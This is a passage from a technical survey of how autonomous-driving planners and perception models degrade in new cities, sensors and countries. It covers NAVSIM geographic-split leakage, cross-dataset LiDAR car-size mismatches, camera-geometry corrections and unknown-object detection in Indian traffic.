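A planner might degrade less than a map model, since it can follow a road without drawing every line correctly. The usual test is NAVSIM, whose PDM score (PDMS, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model) combines safety, progress and comfort by the formula given earlier and is usually reported out of 100. *NAVSIM* measures progress against what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. A plan that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.8 gets 92 points, but it gets zero if it also takes the car a few decimetres off the road.

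NAVSIM excludes easy scenes, so a car that holds its speed and direction scores 22 instead of 79. This makes it harder to score well without looking at the road, but it does not keep training and test streets separate. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6 percent of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They cut this to 0.2 percent by assigning whole regions of all four cities to training, validation or testing.

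Scoring each model only on its own test set would have hidden most of the loss. The planner DiffusionDrive scored 87.7 with the standard split and 85.6 with the geographic one, and Latent TransFuser (LTF) hardly changed. But the two test sets contain different scenes, and a planner without sensors scored 2.3 points higher on the geographic one, so that set may be easier. Poh and colleagues compared both versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. These scenes were often in places where only the standard-split version had trained on other drives.

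The table gives their PDMS results. The last two columns separate the scenes by whether a training drive in the standard split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction.

| Planner | Input | Standard split | Geographic split | Loss | Loss on driven streets | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and LiDAR | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
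| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points must come from other differences between the training sets, such as the mix of cities. The larger losses of the other three planners occur almost entirely on streets that the standard training drives had covered. Planners trained on the standard set did no better on other streets, as they should have if that set were simply better. LTF did worse on those other streets with standard training, but only in Singapore, and the difference disappears when about ten drives by one vehicle are excluded.

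The standard version of DiffusionDrive led by about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, and by almost the same margin on new scenes from familiar streets. Having seen the streets therefore helped this planner nearly as much as having seen the exact scenes.

Most of the loss comes from plans that fail completely. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 percent, while its average on the remaining scenes fell only from 92.5 to 91.1. The extra zeros account for about four fifths of its loss. Leaving the road by more than half a metre was the largest cause. DrivoR also left the road more often, but usually by less than half a metre, so part of its loss comes from small errors that sharply lower the score.

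DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map as a side task, and these maps give more direct evidence of memory. About 65 percent of the map area lies outside the camera images or behind something. The standard version of DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 IoU for road in this hidden area and 0.66 in the visible area. Its lane centre lines were slightly more accurate in the hidden area. After training on other streets, its road score was 0.48 in the hidden area and 0.54 in the visible area. Both planners use only data from the current moment, so they could not have drawn the hidden road from earlier views of it.

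The loss persists without the map task. DiffusionDrive's stayed at about 5.5 points when the task was removed, and LTF's rose from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which has no map task, still lost 3.4 points. These planners evidently learn the places from the driving examples themselves.

Poh and colleagues found a similar pattern on nuScenes with SparseDrive, whose map score fell from 55.1 to 22.3 mAP under a geographic split. The model's average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.08 to 0.79 percent. The Boston-only version described in the previous section was off by more than a metre in every Singapore district, so unfamiliar streets alone probably do not explain its larger error.

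SparseDrive's object detection also dropped, from 41.8 to 32.8 mAP. Yuan and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, regard overlap as a smaller problem for detection because the objects change between drives. The drop is a reason to check detectors on separate streets too, although it does not refute their view, since the two versions used different training and test scenes.

### The dispute over Pittsburgh

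A few months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memorised places were probably not the main reason for high planning scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. The score should have fallen sharply if DrivoR depended mainly on remembering those streets. Removing two towns from the training data of Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, made almost no difference.

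The Pittsburgh test used the two-stage version of NAVSIM, which has an extended score called EPDMS. The first stage uses recorded camera images. The second places the car at nearby positions it might have reached and uses computer-rendered images of the view from there.

Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes only. Without Pittsburgh in training, DiffusionDrive fell from 85.8 to 75.0 PDMS on Pittsburgh scenes and LTF from 79.4 to 68.8, while both lost less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the loss is unrelated to recognising streets. DiffusionDrive and LTF lost even more on the recorded first stage of the two-stage test, 19.4 and 15.9 points of EPDMS respectively.

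The two experiments used different planners and different scenes, and the planner is the less likely reason for their different results. Poh and colleagues did not train DrivoR without Pittsburgh, but on their geographic split it lost 9.1 points on previously driven streets in Pittsburgh, more than twice its average loss on such streets, so it is unlikely to depend less on familiar streets than the other planner. The rendered second stage is a more likely reason. A remembered path may help less when the car starts away from it, and rendered images may make a place harder to recognise. Nobody has tested this directly, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory raises scores on rendered scenes.

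Chance may also explain some or all of the 3.7-point rise in DrivoR's score. LTF's loss in Pittsburgh ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points depending on which training runs Poh and colleagues compared.

The conclusions conflict less than the numbers do. As Löwens and colleagues argued, memory cannot be the main source of DrivoR's score, because the model still scores 89.7 PDMS on streets it has never seen. But memory can add several points, which matters when choosing between leading planners because their scores often differ by less than that.

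Löwens and colleagues show how useful knowledge of a place is on NAVSIM. In their main experiment, they replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. The planner then had information about its own speed and the usual appearance of the place, but not about the current traffic. It scored 91.1 PDMS, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. The score stayed high partly because a car's own motion can indicate the right action, as when it is already braking for a red light. On Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and each scenario starts from a standstill, the same replacement cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. High NAVSIM scores are therefore weak evidence that a planner reacts to other road users, even on a geographic split.

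A planner that has never trained in Pittsburgh has no experience of its streets, road design or driving habits. The 11-point loss from leaving the city out of training combines all of these effects, so it is the more realistic figure for a launch in a new city. A geographic split keeps other parts of Pittsburgh in training, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar streets. Under that split, DiffusionDrive still lost 16.1 points on previously driven streets in Pittsburgh, and LTF lost 7.7. The test scenes were different, but unfamiliar streets may account for much of the 11-point loss.

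### Reading a published score before a move

To interpret a published score, a developer most needs to know how close the nearest training drive came to the test scenes. A standard split measures performance on streets the model has already trained on. A geographic split within the same cities measures performance in new neighbourhoods, and only a test that holds out a whole city measures performance in a new city. If a paper gives only the standard score, a developer should treat it as an upper limit for the new city.

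The loss varies too much to correct benchmark scores by a fixed amount. Map models lost 11 to 15 percent on Argoverse 2 and about half on nuScenes, and planners lost a few points on average but more than ten in Pittsburgh. To measure the loss, a developer has to hold out a comparable city and test on it. Scoring both versions of the model on the same scenes, along with a baseline that has no sensor input, shows how much of the change comes from recognising places.

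Standard scores are more reliable for ranking models than for predicting accuracy. The four NAVSIM planners kept their order on the geographic split, although DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points. Standard scores are a less reliable guide to smaller design choices. Also training MapTRv2 to estimate distances raised its standard nuScenes score from 56.6 to 59.8 mAP, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant benefit on new streets.

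A test can fairly let a model use stored information about a street if the car will also have that information in service. *PreSight* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2024) builds a 3D description of an area from earlier, unlabelled drives and gives it to the model along with the live camera images. The training and test areas are separate, so the model has to learn to use such a description in places it has not trained on. A developer who plans to drive every street before launch could use this kind of test and include those drives in the cost of the move.

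## Why did detectors trained in Germany fail on American cars?

The detectors found most of the cars but drew boxes that were too small. In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested a LiDAR detector trained in Germany on nearby, fully visible American cars. It scored 11.9 AP, compared with 85.3 for a detector trained on the American data. When the researchers corrected only the sizes of the detected boxes, the score rose to 77.1. Some of the size difference may come from how the cars were labelled, and the two datasets also used different LiDAR units. Newer experiments show that camera-based detectors can lose most of their score when only the cameras change, with no change of country.

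### Five datasets, each tested on the others

Wang and colleagues used KITTI from Germany, three American datasets (Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo Open) and nuScenes. They converted all five to KITTI's format and kept only cars within 70 metres and in view of the front camera. They then trained two detectors, PIXOR and PointRCNN, on each dataset and tested them on all five. Both detectors use LiDAR points and no images. PIXOR sorts the points into a grid before detecting cars, while PointRCNN works on the points directly.

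The IoU threshold was 0.7 both in 3D and in the top-down view, which ignores height. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for PointRCNN on the "easy" cars, which are fully visible and within 30 metres.

On Waymo Open, the KITTI-trained detector scored 45.2 top-down and 11.9 in 3D, against 90.1 and 85.3 for the Waymo-trained one. The drop was similar in the other direction, with the Waymo-trained detector scoring 51.9 and 13.1 on KITTI, against 88.0 and 82.5 for the KITTI-trained one. The KITTI-trained detector had only 3,712 training frames, but this is unlikely to explain its failure, because the detector trained on 12,000 frames from Waymo Open failed just as clearly on German cars.

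A detector can also lose accuracy when moved between two American datasets. After training on Argoverse, PointRCNN scored only 40.2 in 3D on Waymo Open, although its top-down score of 83.8 was close to that of the Waymo-trained detector.

### How a detected car can count as missed

LiDAR usually reaches only one or two sides of a car. The detector can measure the near side but has to estimate how far the car extends behind it, based on the cars in its training data. Wang and colleagues found that a Waymo-trained detector drew boxes roughly the size of Waymo's cars around KITTI's smaller ones.

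In their sales figures, which cover four years, the average car sold in Germany was 4.40 metres long, 1.79 wide and 1.49 high, and the average car sold in the United States was 5.15 metres long, 1.93 wide and 1.75 high. If a detector places a box of the German size inside an American car, the box covers 7.9 of the car's 9.9 square metres seen from above, so the IoU is 0.79 and the detection counts. In 3D, the volumes are 11.7 and 17.4 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.67 and the same detection counts as a miss. These scores are the same wherever the box sits, as long as it lies entirely inside the car.

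The sales averages explain why 3D scores fell further than top-down scores, but not why the top-down score on Waymo Open also halved. The labelled boxes, which differ more than the cars on sale, explain that drop.

| Average car | Length, metres | Width, metres | Height, metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in Germany | 4.40 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Labelled in KITTI | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Sold in the United States | 5.15 | 1.93 | 1.75 |
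| Labelled in Lyft | 4.73 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Labelled in Waymo Open | 4.80 | 2.11 | 1.79 |

A KITTI-sized box inside a Waymo-sized one has an IoU of 0.62 top-down and 0.53 in 3D, so it misses the 0.70 limit on both measures. Inside a Lyft-sized box, the top-down IoU is 0.70, right at the limit. The KITTI-trained detector did much better on Lyft than on Waymo, scoring 81.7 top-down against 90.2 for the Lyft-trained one. Argoverse does not fit this pattern. Its cars cover slightly less ground than Lyft cars, so they should have been easier, but the KITTI-trained detector scored only 55.8 on them, against 79.2 for the Argoverse-trained one.

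Some of the size difference between the datasets may come from how the cars were labelled. On average, cars in the other four datasets are 0.78 metres longer than those in KITTI, close to the 0.75 metres in the sales figures, but they are also 0.37 metres wider, compared with only 0.14 in the sales figures. KITTI's boxes are 0.17 metres narrower than the average car sold in Germany, and Waymo's are 0.18 metres wider than the average car sold in the United States, perhaps because Waymo's single vehicle class includes trucks and buses. The mismatch may also have other causes, since Wang and colleagues point out that KITTI dates from 2011 and that car sizes vary within a country.

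### What such a miss means for safety

The evidence suggests that the detector finds most of the traffic despite its AP of 11.9. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI, the scores of detectors trained elsewhere rose quickly, and below a threshold of about 0.4 they matched the KITTI-trained detector. The evidence for American cars is less direct. With true box sizes, the KITTI-trained detector scored 77.1 on Waymo Open and the Waymo-trained detector scored 86.2, so box size accounts for roughly seven eighths of the original gap.

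Correcting car sizes closes a smaller share of the gap for distant cars and on other datasets. Between 50 and 70 metres on Waymo Open, the KITTI-trained detector scored only 31.2 in 3D even with true sizes, against 45.2 for the Waymo-trained one. For easy cars in nuScenes, true sizes closed only about half of the gap.

Whether a short box is dangerous depends on which part of it is wrong. When a car follows a pickup, its LiDAR measures the tailgate directly, so a box 75 centimetres too short can still give the right following distance. But if the detector centres the box on the pickup, the tailgate is about 37 centimetres closer than the box shows. An error at the hidden far end matters when the planner checks whether the gap beyond a parked pickup is large enough to pull into. A half-metre margin would not cover a 75-centimetre error.

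The 3D score does not reflect these differences. In the sales example, the 26-centimetre error in height lowers the IoU about as much as the 75-centimetre error in length, although a planner can usually ignore a car roof that is slightly too low. To judge safety, a developer would need to know how many cars the detector finds at a low IoU threshold, and how accurately it places the side of each car nearest the planned path.

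### Correcting the size

Wang and colleagues tried two corrections that need only the average car size in the target. The simpler one adds the difference between the target and source averages to the length, width and height of every predicted box, with no further training.

The other, which they call statistical normalization, changes the source training data in four steps:

1. Add the difference in average size to every labelled car box.
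2. Stretch or shrink the LiDAR points inside the old box to fit the new one.
3. Put the points back into the scene.
4. Fine-tune the trained detector on the altered scenes.

The table shows the results for the KITTI-trained detector, top-down and in 3D. It also includes fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes from the target.

| Target | Measure | No correction | Shifted predictions | Resized training cars | Ten labelled scenes | Target-trained |
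|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open | Top-down | 45.2 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 90.1 |
| Waymo Open | 3D | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| Lyft | Top-down | 81.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Lyft | 3D | 51.8 | 23.5 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| Argoverse | Top-down | 55.8 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| Argoverse | 3D | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | Top-down | 47.4 | 55.0 | 60.8 | 54.7 | 73.4 |
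| nuScenes | 3D | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |

Resizing the training cars closed 88 percent of the gap in top-down scores on Waymo Open and 56 percent of the gap in 3D scores. Shifting the predicted sizes did about as well top-down but lowered the 3D score on three of the four datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. A larger car returns points over a larger area, so the detector already predicts a somewhat bigger box, and the shift then adds the full size difference. Since the top-down scores rose, the 3D scores must have fallen because the boxes fit worse vertically.

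Between American datasets, where car sizes are similar, resizing helped less and sometimes made detection worse. It lowered the 3D score from 67.4 to 65.0 for the detector moved from Argoverse to Lyft, and from 23.9 to 21.1 for the one moved from Lyft to nuScenes. The simple shift occasionally worked better. It raised the Waymo-trained detector's score on Lyft from 74.5 to 85.3, 2 points below the Lyft-trained detector's.

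The average car size in these experiments came from the target's own labels, which a developer entering a new country would not have. When the average came from sales figures instead, resizing scored 69.9 in 3D on Lyft, close to the 73.3 in the table, but only 22.8 on Waymo Open, compared with 53.3. The extra width of Waymo's boxes could explain much of that shortfall. If so, the corrected boxes may fit the real cars better than the score suggests.

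Using ten labelled scenes from the new location improved 3D detection more than either size correction did on every dataset except nuScenes, so even a little labelling there is worth the effort. Size correction can do less for pedestrians, because their average height varies only from 1.75 to 1.84 metres across the five datasets. It also cannot make up for vehicle types missing from the training data.

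### What a different LiDAR changes

A LiDAR with fewer beams leaves wider gaps between its scan lines. Wang and colleagues list 64 beams over 28 degrees for KITTI and 32 beams over 27 degrees for nuScenes. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring scan lines at a distance of 50 metres are about 39 centimetres apart in KITTI and 76 in nuScenes, so about four lines hit a car 1.5 metres high in KITTI and two in nuScenes. Even the detector trained on nuScenes itself had a top-down detection score of 73.2 within 30 metres but 17.1 between 30 and 50 metres. On Waymo Open, which has about ten times as many points per car, the score of the detector trained on that dataset fell only from 90.4 to 87.5.

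A good sensor in the target dataset can hide the accuracy a detector loses when it is moved. The detector trained on nuScenes had a higher top-down score on Waymo Open (78.8) than on nuScenes (73.4), but on Waymo Open it was still 11 points below the detector trained there.

The number of points affects some detectors more than others. PointRCNN resamples each scene to a fixed number of points, which removes some of the difference between sensors. PIXOR does not, and its Waymo-trained version scored only 9.8 top-down on KITTI. Adding the same resampling raised that score to 28.6 but lowered the KITTI-trained version's score on Waymo from 28.3 to 13.4. The finding that car size matters most therefore applies more to PointRCNN than to LiDAR detectors in general.

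Merging several scans can also even out the density. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), a paper on labelling LiDAR points, combines the five latest nuScenes scans, which span 250 milliseconds. Merging adds detail to parked cars and buildings, but a car crossing at 10 metres per second moves up to 2.5 metres in that time, so its points can smear.

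None of these tests changes only the LiDAR. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) came closer in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*. They recorded data from two vehicles in the same region of Japan and labelled both datasets by the same rules. Their robotaxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and smaller units around it. Their bus has LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners, because its body would block much of the view from a single roof unit. A detector trained on the robotaxi data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus data, while one trained on the bus data scored 62.0.

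Nearly all of the trouble was with detecting other buses. A detector trained on both datasets scored 64.5 mAP on the bus data, 11.4 points more than the one trained on robotaxi data alone. Buses accounted for 10 of those points, as their AP rose from 36.4 to 86.6. Cars gained only 3 points of AP, and pedestrians lost one. The LiDAR layout may matter most for such large vehicles. But the robotaxi-trained detector scored only 49.7 AP on buses even in its own data, so it may instead have had too few examples of them.

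Fine-tuning on a tenth of the bus data raised the robotaxi-trained detector to 61.8 mAP, nearly matching the bus-trained one. Tanaka and colleagues also tried pseudo-labels, which a larger model produces in place of human annotators. These lowered the score to 52.0, mainly by reducing accuracy on bicycles and pedestrians.

Joint training also raised mAP on the robotaxi data, from 58.6 to 63.3. This is unusual, because improving detectors by combining public datasets is notoriously hard, according to *UniFlow* (2025), a paper on estimating motion from LiDAR. The paper suggests inconsistent class definitions as the reason, since combined training did improve motion estimation, which needs no classes. The Japanese result fits this explanation, because its two datasets use the same classes.

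### Why a different camera shifts the estimated distance

A camera model infers distance partly from how large things look. An object of height H at distance d appears in the image with height

h = f × H / d,

where h is in pixels and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. A longer focal length makes everything look bigger. If a model has learned the link between size and distance from one camera, it will estimate

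estimated distance = true distance × f_source / f_target

when used with another.

Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) list in *CoIn3D* a focal length of 1,250 pixels for most nuScenes cameras and 2,050 for Waymo Open. Before training, they shrink the images to 704 pixels wide, which reduces the focal lengths to about 550 and 752. A car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is then about 28 pixels tall in nuScenes and 38 in Waymo Open. A model trained on nuScenes that judged distance by size alone would place the Waymo car at 30 × 550 / 752, or about 22 metres. The nuScenes benchmark allows an error of at most 4 metres, so every Waymo car beyond about 15 metres would count as missed, and its misplaced box would count as a false alarm.

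Differences in camera height cause a similar error. On a flat road, a model can also estimate a car's distance from how far below the horizon its wheels appear, but that gap depends on both focal length and camera height. Waymo's cameras are about 2.1 metres above the ground, and nuScenes's are about 1.5 metres. Even with the focal length corrected, a model trained on nuScenes that relied on this cue would place a car 30 metres away in Waymo's images at 30 × 1.5 / 2.1, or about 21 metres.

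### Building the camera into the model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, proposed a remedy called DG-BEV. The model no longer predicts the distance d in metres but a scaled distance,

d_scaled = (s / c) × d, with s = √(1/f_x² + 1/f_y²),

where f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths and c is the value of s for a reference camera. If the two focal lengths are equal, this reduces to d × f_reference / f. With nuScenes as the reference, the Waymo car at 30 metres has a scaled distance of 22, which matches how large it looks. The system then multiplies the prediction by 752 / 550 to get back to 30 metres.

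DG-BEV also tilts and turns the training images to imitate other camera angles, and trains the model to extract features that don't depend on focal length. Scaling the distance produced most of the improvement, raising the mAP of a nuScenes-trained detector on Waymo Open from 4.0 to 27.2. The other two steps together brought it to 29.7. Adding a standard adaptation technique, which pushes the features of source and target images to look alike, cut the score of the model with scaled distance from 27.2 to 5.4. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the technique suppressed all differences between the datasets, including many that are irrelevant to locating objects.

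*Towards Generalizable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection via Perspective Debiasing* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that detectors which only mark objects in the image cope better with a new dataset than those which place them in 3D. During training, the perspective debiasing method projects the model's bird's-eye-view (BEV) features into virtual cameras at random positions and angles, and penalises the model if objects do not appear where the labelled 3D boxes place them. If unlabelled target images are available, the method uses an ordinary image detector on them in place of labels. The additional networks are needed only for training, so the finished model runs no slower. For models trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft, the method raised mAP from 11.4 to 30.4, and using target images added only 1.2 points more. A model trained on Lyft itself scored 59.8.

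Kuang and colleagues go further and give the model, for each pixel, the focal length, the viewing direction and the distance to the road if it were flat. They also render the training scenes as other cameras would have recorded them. When the detector was trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo Open, the extra camera information alone gave 21.5 mAP, the rendered images alone only 4.1, and the two together 38.1. Varied views evidently help only if the model also receives information about the camera that took them. The table gives vehicle mAP from their comparison, in which all methods start from the same detector.

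| Method | nuScenes to Waymo Open | nuScenes to Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| DG-BEV | 29.7 | 28.7 |
| Perspective debiasing | not tested | 30.4 |
| CoIn3D | 38.1 | 37.5 |
| Target-trained | 55.2 | 60.2 |

The best method still leaves a gap of 17 to 23 points. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a thesis on single-camera detectors, also calls transfer to unseen datasets an unsolved problem.

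### Changing only the cameras

To find out how much of the loss comes from the cameras, Kuang and colleagues re-rendered nuScenes scenes as Waymo's cameras would have recorded them. The streets, cars, weather and labels stayed the same. A detector trained on the original camera layout scored 12.6 mAP on these images, and one trained on the Waymo layout scored 43.6. The cameras alone therefore caused a gap of 31 points, compared with 51 between the real datasets. Most of the loss between these two datasets could easily come from the cameras, but subtracting 31 from 51 does not give the effect of place, because the test scenes differ and the images are reconstructions.

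CoIn3D reached 40.1 on the re-rendered scenes, closing 89 percent of the gap, compared with 67 percent between the real datasets. One would expect this difference if the method corrects for the cameras but not for differences in streets, vehicles and labels.

Accuracy also depends on the vehicle that carries the cameras. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to replay identical traffic scenes for 14 camera layouts on vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine and a heavy lorry. They found that camera geometry alone changed accuracy substantially. A company that moves its software from a saloon to a van for a new city could therefore blame the city for errors caused by the new camera layout.

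Bader and colleagues also propose a measure for estimating the difficulty in advance. It pairs the most similar cameras of two layouts, averages their differences in position, direction and field of view, and adds a penalty if the numbers of cameras differ. For a change from eight cameras to six, the penalty is 0.25 before weighting. In the simulator, layouts that were further apart by this measure generally had larger losses. A developer can calculate it from the calibration data before recording any drives, but it only ranks layouts by difficulty and does not predict how many points a model will lose.

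## What happens when a model meets vehicles, signs or animals missing from its data?

A detector can only report the classes on its list, so it either mislabels an unfamiliar object or doesn't report it. Objects that resemble a known class are more likely to get that class's label, while very different ones usually go unreported. Models can also do worse on classes they were trained to recognize. In a comparison that left out auto-rickshaws, a model trained on Cityscapes, whose images come mostly from Germany, scored 34 mIoU on Indian roads, about half the score of a model trained in India. Foreign traffic signs have become a smaller problem. After training on signs from many other countries, a standard model correctly classified 89 percent of the signs in datasets it had not trained on, and the best model 94 percent.

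### Wrong class, no box or a bad box

Many detectors compute a score z for each class on their list, plus one for background, and convert the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A detector's class probabilities always add up to one and depend only on the differences between its class scores. Suppose a detector trained on cars and motorcycles is shown an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi common in India. If the scores are 2 for car, 1 for motorcycle and 0 for background, the detector reports a car with a probability of 67 percent. Scores of −4, −5 and −6 would give the same result. A high probability therefore means only that the label fits better than the other options, and it may still fit poorly.

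Other detectors score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object can score low on all of them. The detector then usually doesn't report the object, because developers set a minimum confidence to limit false alarms. Training also teaches a detector to ignore everything outside its labelled classes. For instance, if some training images show unlabelled rickshaws, the detector learns to treat them as background.

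Even if the detector finds the object, its box may be the wrong size, much as the German-trained detectors drew boxes too small for American cars. If a detector mistakes a 2.6-metre-long rickshaw for a car and draws a 4.4-metre-long box, the box covers 1.8 metres of empty road. The motion forecast may also be wrong. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the India Driving Dataset, notes that auto-rickshaws behave very differently from cars and are less likely to follow traffic discipline. A module that predicts that cars will stay in their lanes could be wrong about a rickshaw labelled as a car.

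A wrong label is often the least harmful of these errors because the planner still has an obstacle to avoid. If the model produces no box, the car depends on another output, such as an occupancy map, to show that something is in the way.

### How often detectors notice unknown objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how many objects detectors find in photographs that contain only objects outside their training classes. The detectors were trained on either Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, or BDD100K, an American driving dataset. Some of the objects in the test photographs, such as foxes and zebras, looked somewhat like Pascal VOC classes such as dogs and horses, and others were very different.

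To recognise unknown objects, the researchers added methods that mark a box as unknown if its class probabilities or the network's internal features look unusual. The methods correctly identified about 14 percent of unknown objects that were similar to the training classes. With the detectors trained on driving data, whose classes differ most from the objects in the photographs, methods based on class probabilities identified about 3 percent and those based on internal features about 9 percent.

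In the older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues set out to improve, a standard detector trained on BDD100K drew no box around most of the unknown objects. It produced no box at all in 59 percent of the photographs from one source and 45 percent of those from another. A method that only examines existing boxes cannot recover these objects. Lowering the detector's minimum confidence could recover some of them, but this usually causes more false alarms.

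These percentages do not show how often a car would miss an unknown object on the road. The test images are ordinary photographs, so a detector trained on driving data faced unfamiliar surroundings as well as unfamiliar objects. Objects similar to a known class are easier to find but also easier to mistake for that class, and this pattern applies to driving better than the percentages do. For example, a detector will probably give an unfamiliar van some vehicle label but may give a fallen ladder no label at all.

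*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) ran a more realistic test on real roads, in clear weather, rain and snow, and at night. The unknown objects were all on or right beside the road, and include ladders, shopping carts, office chairs and cardboard boxes. Models trained on 19 known classes scored how unusual each LiDAR point looked. When the best method caught 95 percent of the points on unknown objects, it also wrongly flagged 33 percent of the points on known classes as unknown.

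A false-alarm rate of one third is far too high because unknown objects return so few points. If they account for 3 of every 1,000 points, catching 95 percent of them gives 2.85 correct points, but flagging a third of the rest adds about 329 wrong ones. The IoU for unknown objects is then below 1 percent. In the actual test, with a threshold chosen on separate data, the best method reached 1.1 percent. Labeling so many points as unknown also cut that method's mIoU on the known classes from 41.0 to 23.0.

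A car could not drive if it treated a third of its surroundings as unknown obstacles. Its developer would have to set a stricter threshold and accept more misses. The test makes the task look somewhat harder than it is in practice, because the models process only one frame at a time. A real object stays in place from frame to frame, while some false alarms may not. A car also doesn't need to detect every point on a ladder to avoid it.

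Yan and colleagues found that adding camera images did not reliably improve results. In one model, the images raised the mIoU for known classes by 13.5 points on ordinary routes but lowered it by 2.7 points on separate routes with unknown objects. The best LiDAR model scored 17 points lower on the routes with unknown objects than on the ordinary ones, even though this score covered only known classes. The two sets of routes also differ in streets and conditions, so unfamiliar surroundings probably account for much of that drop.

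### Vehicles and road edges in India

The India Driving Dataset contains 10,004 labelled images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Varma and colleagues added labels for auto-rickshaws, billboards, animals and kerbs, which have no class in Cityscapes. A model trained on Cityscapes has to label the pixels of a rickshaw or billboard as something else. Billboards can be useful landmarks, but they also appear on vehicles, such as driving-school cars.

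Varma and colleagues also found that models trained on Cityscapes often labelled flat ground beside Indian roads as road, even where driving on it could be unsafe. In Cityscapes, a pavement or barrier usually marks where the road ends, but many Indian roads merge gradually into mud that a car can cross if it has to, and dirt may cover the road itself. The researchers' labels therefore distinguish normal road, ground that is drivable but unsafe, and flat ground that a car cannot use. A model trained with these labels recognised muddy areas much better.

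Varma and colleagues also trained the same network on each dataset and tested it on the other. The table shows IoU for some of the 16 shared classes, and the last row gives the mean over all 16.

| Class | Cityscapes-trained, tested in India | India-trained, tested in India | India-trained, tested on Cityscapes | Cityscapes-trained, tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 72 | 92 | 81 | 98 |
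| Pavement | 22 | 68 | 26 | 84 |
| Person | 30 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
| Car | 58 | 89 | 85 | 94 |
| Motorcycle | 47 | 80 | 34 | 60 |
| Truck | 30 | 79 | 16 | 56 |
| Bus | 19 | 78 | 17 | 78 |
| Traffic sign | 19 | 60 | 25 | 77 |
| Traffic light | 8 | 38 | 21 | 67 |
| Mean of 16 classes | 34 | 70 | 49 | 76 |

The domain gap is 36 points in India and 27 points on Cityscapes. Auto-rickshaws and billboards don't contribute directly to either gap because they are not among the shared classes. They may still lower the scores of other classes, for example if the Cityscapes-trained model labels rickshaws as cars and the test counts those pixels.

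The India-trained model recognised people and cars in Cityscapes nearly as well as the model trained there, but the Cityscapes-trained model did far worse than the India-trained one on Indian images. This may be because Indian traffic is more varied. Varma and colleagues describe vehicles from a wider range of years and with more wear, as well as many motorcycles carrying several people. The Indian dataset also has about twice as many images, so variety may not be the only reason. Both models lost most of their score on buses, pavements and signs when tested on the other dataset. The design of these depends heavily on the country, and varied traffic in the training data does little to prepare a model for a bus of a different shape.

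Differences in labelling probably explain only a small part of these gaps, because the annotators practised on Cityscapes images until their labels matched the originals more than 95 percent of the time. But the cameras differed, and Varma and colleagues also observed poor predictions in heavy shadow and low light. Geographic leakage may also have widened the gap, because Varma and colleagues assigned whole Indian drives at random to training or testing.

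A model trained on BDD100K scored 32 mIoU in India, but its IoU was exactly zero for pavements, walls, fences, signs and traffic lights. These zeros suggest a mismatch between the two sets of labels more than a complete failure to recognise the objects.

### What local training data can and cannot fix

More recently, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) collected 26,646 images from about 2,800 street cameras in Bengaluru (formerly Bangalore) for *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*. They took detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and trained them further on the Indian images. The best detector then scored 0.67 mAP on cars, buses and trucks, compared with 0.40 for COCO-trained weights. Across all the detectors they trained, the gain ranged from about 0.08 to 0.32.

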